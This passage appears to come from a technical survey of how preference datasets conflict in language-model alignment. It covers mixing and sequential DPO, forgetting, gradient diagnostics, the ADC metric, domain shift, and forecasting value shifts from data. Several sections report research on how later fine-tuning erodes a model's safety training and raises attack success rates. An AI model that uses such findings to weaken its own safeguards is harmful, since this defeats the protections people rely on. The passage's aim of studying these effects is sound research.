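Training on only one preference severely damaged the model's performance on the other, even though the prompts named the preference. Training on both removed nearly all of the damage. Wang and colleagues also found that the model did badly on a preference with zero weight, but that even a small weight helped a great deal. Similarly, the curves that Bai and colleagues found were steep at the ends, where leaving out one kind of data was far worse than including a little of it.

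Pairing the answers in a single loss matters less consistently. On a second dataset, Llama-3.1-8B reached 98.7% and 94.7% with both ordinary and paired fine-tuning. On the dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.0% with paired fine-tuning and 59.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

A distance would show a conflict in this data only if its input left out the name of the preference. Without the name, the two sets contain the same dilemmas with opposite answers, so no model can satisfy both, whereas including it means that no input appears in both sets and one model can learn both. For Qwen2.5-3B, the errors of the paired model add up to 0.30 and those of the two specialists to 0.29, so the estimated excess joint error is about 0.01. Cross-evaluation would have suggested a serious conflict, since on each preference the other preference's specialist did about 50 percentage points worse. A developer therefore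 needs to compute distances on exactly the input that the model will have in use.

In practice, users rarely state their preferences so clearly. Wang and colleagues suggest inferring them from a few examples of a user's past choices, but a wrong guess would make the model follow the opposite preference. They acknowledge that they tested only a few preferences, each with two clear opposites. One label wouldn't describe someone who wants cautious answers about medicine and bold ones about travel.

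*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* applies a similar idea to models that generate images. Each training pair has a human label and four automatic scores: one for aesthetics, one for how well the image matches the prompt (CLIP), and two for general quality (PickScore and HPSv2). During training, the model also receives a list of which image won on each of these five measures. When generating an image, it can be directed toward a "win" on all five.

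The researchers trained several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same amount of data and compared their images with the original model's on six automatic measures. Averaged over those measures, ordinary DPO won 66.7% of the time. It won 59.0% when trained only on pairs whose labels conflicted and 78.7% when trained only on pairs without conflicts. The conditioned model won about 81% when trained on random pairs and 77.0% when trained only on conflicting pairs, so the extra information let it learn from data that was of little use to ordinary DPO. Resolving conflicts doesn't account for the whole improvement, though, because a conditioned model trained on the human label alone averaged 73.5%, nearly half of the way from ordinary DPO to the full method.

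The correlations between the five labels would have poorly predicted which qualities trade off. Aesthetics had nearly the same correlation with CLIP (−0.07) as with PickScore (−0.05). But when the researchers told the trained model to aim for aesthetics as well as the human label and PickScore, its win rate rose from 81.5% to 94.8% on aesthetics and from 83.1% to 86.0% on PickScore, while falling from 57.2% to 49.1% on CLIP.

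## What happens when they are trained on one after the other?

Developers can't always mix their preference datasets, because new data often arrives after they have trained a model on the old. They then train the existing model further on the new data alone. *LifeAlign* (2025), which proposes a remedy, describes the loss of earlier values as a general failing of traditional alignment methods. Developers also commonly do supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before preference training. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that doing both at once gives a better compromise than doing one after the other. But a developer with two preference datasets also needs to know whether they will interfere with each other, and which behaviour will suffer.

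### Four pairs of objectives, in both orders

The most direct evidence comes from Bhandari and colleagues' study of sequential DPO. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added matrices. In this study, the added matrices had about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the total. Each stage was a single pass through at most 9,000 comparisons.

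Two of their four pairs of objectives set helpfulness against harmlessness, one using data from HH-RLHF and the other from PKU-SafeRLHF. HelpSteer2 has separate ratings for several qualities of each response, so they could build one dataset that prefers the more verbose response and another that prefers the more coherent one. They used UltraFeedback to build datasets for instruction following and honesty, as an example of compatible objectives.

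They trained on each pair in both orders and tested both objectives after every stage. The reference was always the original model, so an accuracy of 50% again means no change. The table shows how the second stage affected accuracy on the first objective. The last column gives the accuracy on the first objective for a model trained only on the second.

| First objective | Second objective | Margin on the first, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy on the first, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy after training on the second alone |
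|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
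| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback honesty | Instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training, while the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training. Accuracy stayed above 50% in both cases, so the model kept part of what it had learned. On UltraFeedback, both objectives improved in either order. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strong preference for harmlessness grew after helpfulness training.

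With the order reversed on PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points even though the average margin nearly doubled. This can happen when margins grow a lot on some pairs and fall slightly below zero on many others. A developer who tracked only the average margin would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual pairs, using a measure that averages over the length of each response and doesn't involve the original model. After harmlessness training, only 39.3% of the helpful pairs in HH-RLHF improved, and the quarter that the model had ranked most confidently lost the most. On UltraFeedback, about 80% of pairs improved, and the most confident quarter gained the most. This measure sometimes disagrees with accuracy relative to the original model. When coherence training followed verbosity training, 60.9% of verbosity pairs improved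 on this measure, but accuracy fell by 6 points. Anyone testing whether a distance predicts losses should therefore choose the measure of loss in advance.

Averages also hide changes in what models know. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterward. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and gains on other questions often offset it. When instruction-tuned models were trained further on large reasoning datasets, no single factor explained how much they forgot. The study measured knowledge, not preferences, but its results are also evidence against the idea that later training always erodes what a model learned earlier.

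The results for preferences come from one model, one random seed and LoRA training. On HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by 5.6 points in one order and 10.7 in the other. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points for each drop and about 6 for the difference between them, treating the measurements as independent. The evidence that accuracy fell on both objectives is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell more on helpfulness.

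### One distance, two orders

A symmetric distance has the same value whichever dataset comes first, so it can't predict a 23.6% loss in one order and a 68.8% loss in the other for HH-RLHF. The Wasserstein distance, the excess joint error and EPIC all have this limitation, but cross-evaluation doesn't, because it gives a separate number for each direction.

A simple model shows how order can matter even when the distance between two tasks is fixed. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study linear regression with p parameters and n examples per task, where n is smaller than p. Write w₁ and w₂ for the true parameters of the two tasks, and r for 1 − n/p. Leaving out a noise term that is the same in both orders, the expected rise in error on the first task is

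$$\mathbb{E}[F] = \frac{n}{p}\Big(\|w_2 - w_1\|^2 - r\,\|w_1\|^2\Big).$$

Training on n examples determines the values in only a share n/p of the directions in parameter space, so the first stage leaves an error of r‖w₁‖². The second stage then overwrites a random share n/p of the directions with the second task's values. In those directions, the squared distance between the tasks replaces the leftover error.

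The distance is the same in either order, but the last term depends on the strength of the task trained first. Suppose n is half of p, the squared strengths are 1 and 4, and the squared distance is 5. The error on the first task then rises by 2.25 if the weaker task is trained first and by 1.5 if the stronger one is.

The language model results follow a similar pattern. In all four pairs, the objective with the smaller margin after its own training lost more accuracy in the second stage, or gained less. But the mechanism may differ. In the regression model, a strong task loses less because the first stage left more of it unlearned. That explanation is hard to reconcile with harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, where accuracy had already reached 95.6%. A simpler explanation is that a large margin can shrink a lot before it changes sign.

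A developer needs to know the strength of each dataset's signal as well as the direction of its preferences. Many distances, including EPIC and the disagreement rate between reward models, discard strength. A short training run on each dataset would show how fast its margins grow.

Training order affected the final models less than the percentage losses suggest. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, swapping the order changed each objective's final accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.8 points. On HH-RLHF, final helpfulness accuracy was 57.8% when helpfulness was trained last and 55.4% when it was trained first. Harmlessness accuracy was higher when harmlessness was trained first (61.4%) than when it was trained last (59.7%). A symmetric distance might therefore still help predict final accuracy on the two objectives, even though it can't predict how much accuracy each one loses during training.

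With more than two datasets, pairwise distances alone don't determine the best order. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) shows that, in a linear model, the final error depends on the order even when all pairwise similarities are fixed. It recommends starting with the least typical tasks and placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) proves that a larger gap between two tasks never lowers its bound on forgetting, and its experiments favour placing similar tasks close together. The disagreement may come partly from different measures, since Li and Hiratani minimise the total error on all tasks at the end, not the drop in performance after each task. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) treats each task as preparation for the next and so arrives at an asymmetric distance.

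### Losses without opposite labels

The losses on HH-RLHF occurred even though its two parts share only 0.86% of their prompts and contain no flipped labels. Bhandari and colleagues found no exact flips in the other three pairs of objectives either. The count of flipped labels is therefore zero both for HH-RLHF, where performance on both objectives fell, and for UltraFeedback, where it rose.

An input divergence would probably have done somewhat better, because HH-RLHF had the largest proportional loss and is the only one of the four whose two objectives use separately collected prompts. But helpfulness lost almost as much accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF (9.9 points) as on HH-RLHF (10.7 points), even though both PKU-SafeRLHF objectives use the same prompts and responses.

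Reward models can reveal a conflict that doesn't show up in the shared comparisons. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to score responses from a model optimised for neither. On HH-RLHF prompts, the two reward models agreed on the better response in only 26.0% of pairs, while unrelated scores would agree in 50%. Two rewards used in summarisation agreed in 43.8% of pairs. Training separate models for different balances between these two rewards changed the results only slightly.

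This is encouraging evidence that strongly opposed reward models indicate a real tradeoff, but it isn't a test of sequential training. Two reward models might also rank most of the response pairs in a dataset the same way but rank the language model's own outputs differently.

Cross-evaluation can be checked against the sequential results using the last column of the earlier table, which gives a model's accuracy on the first objective after training on the second alone. Across the eight training orders, this accuracy correlates at 0.91 with the change in the first objective during the second stage. The first objective improved slightly in the three orders where this accuracy was above 70%, and fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points in the five where it was between 38% and 52%.

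The correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between these two groups. Among the five orders with losses, cross-evaluation doesn't predict which loss will be larger. The eight orders also come from only four pairs of objectives, and Bhandari and colleagues did not set out to test this. Still, this is some of the closest available evidence that a measure taken before sequential training can predict its outcome.

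Cross-evaluation would also avoid the 42 second-stage runs needed to test every ordered pair of seven datasets. Li and Hiratani likewise estimated the similarity of image classification tasks from how well a network trained on one task did on another, and their rules for ordering tasks improved performance on three image datasets.

### Do the second stage's updates oppose the first's?

An obvious explanation for the losses is that the second dataset pushes the model's parameters in the opposite direction from the first. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small parameter changes raise it fastest. If g_old and g_new are the gradients for the two objectives, one small training step on the new objective with step size η changes the old objective's loss by about

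$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} = -\eta\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|\,\|g_{\text{new}}\|\cos\theta.$$

The cosine is 1 when the objectives require the same change, −1 when they require exactly opposite changes, and 0 when the step has no immediate effect on the old objective.

Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine five to eight times during each second stage, comparing the current gradient with one computed from a fixed batch of first-stage comparisons. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight orders. They take these near-zero values as evidence against direct opposition as the main cause, and consider gradual drift, a difference in signal strength or the absence of first-stage data more likely. They caution that they measured only the LoRA parameters, used a single reference batch and can't establish causes this way.

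The cosines were also close to zero on UltraFeedback (+0.004 and −0.001), even though training on either objective greatly improved the other. The measure failed to detect this agreement between objectives, so it might miss opposition as well.

Noise could explain a near-zero cosine between gradients from two datasets. A gradient from a small batch of comparisons depends partly on which comparisons are in the batch, and the noise in two separate batches points in unrelated directions. If the shared signal accounts for 5% of the squared length of each gradient, a true cosine of −0.14 would appear as −0.007. The cosine between two batches from the same dataset would provide a baseline. If it is also near zero, a near-zero cosine between two datasets is only weak evidence that the true cosine is near zero.

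A second diagnostic has a similar problem. Bhandari and colleagues found that the second stage moved the LoRA parameters at nearly a right angle to their values after the first stage, and concluded that it did not directly reverse the first stage's changes. But LoRA normally starts half of its matrices at random values. At the default scale, those values alone give an adapter of this size a length of about 48.9, and the measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4. The second stage's movement was therefore compared mostly with random starting values, not with what the first stage had learned. Subtracting the starting values would make the comparison more informative. Bhandari and colleagues treat this diagnostic only as supporting evidence, because rescaling the LoRA matrices can change the result without changing the model.

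Gradient cosines can detect strong opposition. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a quarter of the new training examples were harmful, and the cosine between the new gradient and a safety gradient stayed negative throughout training. Removing the opposing part of each update preserved the model's safety.

A single cosine for the whole model can also hide local conflicts. If the gradients oppose each other in some parts of the network and agree in others, the overall cosine may be near zero. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore computes a separate score for each attention head, a component that controls how the model combines information from different parts of the text. The score is (1 − cos θ)/2, which ranges from 0 when the gradients point in the same direction to 1 when they point in opposite directions.

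Comparing whole training runs avoids much of the batch noise. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each objective as a direction in parameter space and finds a moderate positive cosine similarity between helpfulness and harmlessness, which fits the small tradeoff between them in its experiments. However, a developer can compute these directions only after training on both objectives.

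### Alignment Dimension Conflict

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, proposed Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC), an early measure of conflict that also relies on further training. One of the data mixtures in the earlier comparison of mixing and merging used this metric. ADC applies to a dataset with n parts, or dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

The developer first trains a reward model on all the dimensions together and records its accuracy u_s on each dimension s. The developer then makes n copies and trains each one further on a single dimension i, which gives new accuracies u_{i,s}. ADC averages the squared losses on the other dimensions:

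$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i}\big(\min\{u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

Suppose further training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 12 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 4. ADC is (144 + 16)/2 = 80. Two losses of about 9 points each would give nearly the same score. Because the average doesn't show which dimension suffers from training on which, a developer concerned about training order should keep the full table of losses.

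Wu and colleagues used ADC to evaluate Hummer, a dataset they made by having GPT-4 sort comparisons from UltraFeedback into six dimensions chosen to conflict as little as possible. They also trained reward models further on single dimensions and used those reward models to train language models. The last column of the table below shows the average increase in the share of the language models' responses that GPT-4 rated as most harmful.

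| Dataset | Dimensions | ADC | Increase in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 | 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 1.4 |
| Hummer | 6 | 14.4 | 0.4 |

The ADC for Hummer in this table is for ordinary training. Wu and colleagues also tried balanced sampling, which gives more weight to dimensions on which the reward model is doing badly, and this lowered the score to 11.0. Without balanced sampling, Hummer's ADC is 5.9 times lower than HH-RLHF's and 4.7 times lower than UltraFeedback's. These figures don't support their claim that, even without balanced sampling, ADC is 8–10 times lower for Hummer and its filtered version, Hummer-F, than for the other datasets. Only one comparison reaches a factor of 8, between HH-RLHF and Hummer-F with balanced sampling, at 8.8.

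Squaring also makes the differences look larger. If the losses are in percentage points, taking square roots gives typical losses of 9.2 points for HH-RLHF and 3.8 for Hummer, which differ by a factor of 2.4. Noise raises the score too, because ADC counts accidental losses but not accidental gains. With 1,000 test pairs per dimension and an accuracy of about 70%, sampling error alone would add about 2 to the score. The datasets also have different numbers and kinds of dimensions, so a lower score may partly reflect how the data was divided.

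Ranking the datasets by ADC gives the same order as ranking them by harmful responses, as a useful predictor should. But there are only three datasets, and the increases are small compared with the starting rate of about 12%. Direction also matters. In another test, further training of the HH-RLHF reward model on helpfulness raised its jailbreak rate by 6.2 points, while further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points.

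Using ADC to forecast what will happen to a reward model is circular, because computing it requires the training whose effects the developer wants to predict. Using it to forecast what will happen to a language model is less circular, since the reward model might serve as a trial run that takes less compute. For seven datasets, ADC requires one reward model trained on all of them and seven rounds of further training. It is still unclear whether a loss in the reward model reliably predicts a loss in the language model.

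Other predictors need the finished model. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting closely follows how much fine-tuning changes the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting point. This helps explain forgetting, but a developer can't measure the change until after training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores pairs from HH-RLHF for risk before training on them, but it tests those scores against the loss of general abilities, not of another preference.

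### The same labels, three algorithms

The effect of a preference dataset also depends on what the model learned earlier and on the training algorithm. In *Value Drifts* (2025, ICLR 2026), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question at many points during post-training and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

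Supervised fine-tuning set most of these positions early on. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

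Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which fits abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13, better than climate change, where one algorithm raised the probability of support by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same position and differ only in style or tone. A large distance between two such datasets might therefore reflect stylistic preferences and have little to do with the model's positions on these topics.

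To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a large value gap. For 9,453 prompts, another language model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. They labelled the supporting response as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing response in the other. The two versions are a real example of the reversed copy discussed earlier.

They trained models on each version with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. For the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, training on the supportive labels raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but left it unchanged with PPO. With the labels reversed, PPO lowered it by only 0.02. So two datasets with opposite labels on every pair produced almost the same behaviour under PPO but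 very different behaviour under another algorithm.

Part of the gap comes from the settings, since weakening PPO's penalty on changes from the starting model allowed larger shifts. The starting model also mattered. DPO strongly amplified support, which the fine-tuned model already expressed fairly often, but when the labels favoured opposition, DPO shifted the model toward opposition without making it the dominant position. A distance that predicts losses well for one starting model trained with DPO therefore needs retesting before a developer relies on it for another model or for PPO.

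## Can the data alone forecast how training will change behaviour?

A developer can compute two kinds of forecast before training. The first measures how similar two datasets are. If they are similar, the developer hopes that training on one will do little harm to what a model learned from the other. The second estimates the direction in which a single dataset will shift a model's behaviour, for example toward fewer refusals. Most tests of the first kind use ordinary fine-tuning data, which consists of example answers for a model to imitate. Several tests of the second kind use real preference pairs, and their results are more encouraging, though they come from only a few datasets.

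### Nearness and performance in a new domain

Of the more than 40 language-processing studies of domain divergence listed in the survey by Kashyap and colleagues, only four used a divergence to predict how well a model would do in a new domain. The rest used divergences to select training data or to make the features of two domains more alike. The survey covered only methods for target domains without labels, so it did not address conflict between two sets of labels.

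A model may also do worse in a new domain because the new domain is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* compared how well two measures correlate with the drop from source to target performance. One was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains. The other was the difference between the scores models get when trained and tested within each domain. For fine-tuned models, the score difference had a correlation of 0.91 with the drop in natural language inference and 0.86 in question answering, while the divergence had correlations of 0.02 and −0.02. Part of this contrast is to be expected, because the drop includes any difference in difficulty. Still, the results mean that a low score on a second dataset is weak evidence that distance caused the problem.

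The same issue arises with preference data. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In one experiment, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. In another, models trained on answers from an engineering forum had to answer cooking questions. A language model compared each output with a reference response. The table shows how often it preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to the references. GRPO, like PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model.

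| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| DPO alone | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

The study did not compute a divergence between the Reddit and news datasets, but any distance between them would be the same in every row, while the gap ranges from −15 to 47 points. The gap also depended on the starting model. With the open model Olmo-3-7B, it was at most one point after DPO, mainly because DPO hardly changed that model's win rate on either kind of summary.

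A large gap also doesn't mean training did damage. Llama had a gap of 29 points before training on Reddit preferences, and DPO on those preferences improved its news summaries as well. For a developer worried about losing a behaviour, the change in the target score matters more than the gap.

The gap between the two forums after DPO never exceeded 3.3 points for either model. The researchers suggest that readers of both forums reward clear and direct answers. However, models trained on the engineering forum often treated cooking as an engineering problem, and the judge often accepted these answers as helpful. A judge with a general idea of helpfulness may therefore miss a difference in what the two groups want.

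### When similar data does more damage

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that later training weakens a model's safety training more when the two resemble each other. They used example answers rather than preference pairs. A developer might expect the opposite from Theorem 2, which guarantees good transfer when the divergence and the joint error are both small.

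They trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations mixed with safe responses to harmful prompts. To choose these safety examples, they represented each one by a language model's internal features at the example's last token and computed its average cosine similarity to the data for a later task. They trained separate models with the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones and a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on the later task, which was either Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows harmfulness scores after this fine-tuning, with higher scores meaning more harmful responses.

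| Safety examples | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All (about 7,700) | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Before the later fine-tuning, models with the same number of safety examples had nearly identical scores, about 7% with 5,000 examples and 21–22% with 1,000. In all four comparisons, the model with the most similar safety examples ended up more harmful than the one with the least similar.

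The effect is small, though. All the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many, a 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, treating the two measurements as independent. After training on Alpaca, the random 1,000 examples did worst, which wouldn't happen if damage rose steadily with similarity. The number of safety examples also mattered more than their similarity. Using all of them lowered the score after Alpaca by 7.3 points compared with the best set of 5,000.

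Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples overfits, so that later training on similar data easily undoes it. Another possible explanation is that training on one example most affects how the model treats similar examples, for better or worse. Alpaca mostly trains the model to comply with requests, while the safety examples mostly train it to refuse, so similarity could help compliance spread to prompts that the model should refuse. In the sequential DPO study by Bhandari and colleagues, by contrast, the two UltraFeedback objectives drew on the same collection of responses, and training on either one improved the other. If this explanation is right, the similarity between two datasets affects how strongly training on one changes the behaviour learned from the other, and the labels determine whether that change is a gain or a loss. No experiment has yet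 varied similarity and labels separately.

### Why small overlap may not protect a behaviour

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) doubt that similarity can explain safety losses at all. They call the degradation "task-dependent (not similarity based)" and cite earlier studies in which natural measures of data overlap poorly predicted a task's effect. Their argument weakens the case for similarity as a general predictor, but it does not refute the result from comparing similar and dissimilar safety examples, because they did not repeat that comparison.

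Their theory addresses why ordinary fine-tuning often harms safety, even though safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in a model's parameter space. If fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction, about d/n of the squared movement would fall within d sensitive directions out of n. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion parameters, that is one part in 3 million, so fine-tuning should be harmless.

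Springer and colleagues argue that the first step may avoid the sensitive directions while later steps bend toward them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting parameters θ\*, and let t be training time. For small t, the movement is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is the initial direction of movement. The second comes from the curvature of the loss and can point into the sensitive directions even if g does not. In that case, movement in those directions grows as t². The damage to the behaviour is approximately proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

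This is another reason to distrust forecasts based only on the first gradient step, besides the noise that can hide opposition between gradients in sequential DPO. However, the result applies to early training and assumes that curvature pushes toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure that push directly because that takes too much computation.

An "overlap score" measures how far fine-tuning moved a model's parameters in sensitive directions. In tests that trained all the parameters of two small models, the score mostly separated datasets that made the models more harmful from those that had less effect. It didn't do so for LoRA. Because the score requires the parameter changes produced by fine-tuning, it could warn a developer before a model's release, but not before its training.

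Opposing gradients are another proposed explanation for safety losses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on small sets of ordinary instruction examples and measured how often attacks got harmful answers from it. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted less with safety reduced the damage in five of six comparisons with random examples. Even then, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it.

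Their results also depended heavily on the training method. With the same number of ordinary examples, about three quarters of attacks succeeded after full-parameter training, but fewer than 3% did after LoRA training. LoRA's protection weakened with more data.

### Which way does a dataset push?

A forecast of whether training will increase or decrease a behaviour has to use the preference labels, because reversing the labels should reverse the forecast. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a project from the MATS research programme, tested such forecasts on 265 values, including "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". The researchers wanted to use the training data and the model as it was before training to predict how much each value would rise or fall.

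The researchers measured values with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each answer favoured the two values, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into one score per value. They mainly studied Olmo-3-7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the data from every training stage. Scores for safety-related values rose when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell during DPO, and changed much less during the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

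For DPO, the forecast based on activations, a model's internal features, works roughly as follows. Let φ(x, y) be the features for a prompt and response, and let u_k be a direction in the same feature space that represents value k, computed from responses that express the value to different degrees. The forecast for value k is

$$p_k = \bar v \cdot u_k, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big].$$

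v̄ is the average of the difference vectors between chosen and rejected responses. Gradients of the training loss and embeddings from a separate text model were also tried.

A positive p_k doesn't mean that value k will rise, because the direction u_k may contain something generic, such as a polished style, that almost any dataset would favour. The researchers therefore used only the order of the forecasts. They compared it with the order of the actual changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

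In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper from the same project, Sun, Conmy and Engels report the clearest result, a rank correlation of 0.741 between forecast and actual changes during Olmo's DPO stage. That is strong for a calculation on real preference pairs that involves no training. But they also found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and that their method had probably just detected this.

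This makes the correlation much weaker evidence than 265 separate successes would be. If most values rise or fall with refusal, a method that correctly predicts whether refusals will become more or less common gets much of the order right. Random guessing would be right about that half the time. Success on many different datasets would be better evidence than a high correlation on one.

The longer study provides some of this evidence. Correlations were generally positive across several models and datasets. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for imitation training. Training on a dataset of buggy code made a model's values less safe, which activations forecast with some success but text embeddings did not. To reduce the influence of refusals, the researchers wrote new questions that models were less likely to refuse. Changes in value scores were still somewhat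 related to refusal, though less than before. Some forecasts, but not all, did better than refusal alone could explain.

The forecast failed in three cases: Olmo's two stages of imitation training, and DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF. In that dataset, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that the model would become safer. It became less safe because training made it more like the chosen responses, which were still much less safe than what it would have written by itself. A forecast that compares only the two responses in each pair leaves out the starting model's own behaviour, which in this case determined the direction of the change.

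Another limitation is that the formula gives forecasts of equal size and opposite sign for a dataset and a copy with its labels reversed, but their actual effects may not be equal and opposite. The researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 of its DPO pairs with the original labels, which push toward less safety, and again with the labels reversed. The reversed labels changed the model's values more, and refusal explained those changes better. It was apparently easier to make this model safer than to undo the safety it had already learned.

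The method's forecasts from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from the full dataset, which suggests that the signal was spread widely across the examples. This helps a developer who wants to test a pilot batch of labels, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare topic. If a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 100 about self-harm, a 1% sample will include about one.

In the closest experiment to a test of conflict between datasets, researchers split the helpful part of HH-RLHF by whether each pair pushed toward more or less safety. DPO on only the "less safe" half made Olmo less safe than DPO on the whole dataset, despite using fewer pairs. Similarly, training on only the safer half of WildChat, which contains conversations instead of preference pairs, increased safety more than training on all of it. These results suggest that opposing examples partly cancel out in combined training,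 and that the average direction of a mixture is a useful guide to its effect. Training on only the half that opposed a dataset's overall effect produced smaller and less predictable changes.

The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. That seems fair, since their method often forecasts better than chance but ranks changes instead of estimating their size, and it can wrongly predict whether safety will improve or worsen.

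### Forecasts for particular behaviours

A developer may care more about a specific change, such as answering unsafe requests, than about the order of 265 values. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, forecasts such changes from training on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3's DPO stage. Bhalla and colleagues made the forecasts using sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues had used to describe datasets, and then trained language models on the data to test them.

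They first grouped related autoencoder features into clusters, such as those active in refusals. Next, they grouped preference pairs by the features that appeared in either response, ignoring which of the two was the chosen one. Only then did they use the labels. For feature cluster m in pair i, the score u_im is positive if its features appear more in the chosen response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They then compared the average score ū_m inside a group of pairs B_k with the average over all other pairs:

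$$D_{k,m} = \bar u_m(B_k) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs}).$$

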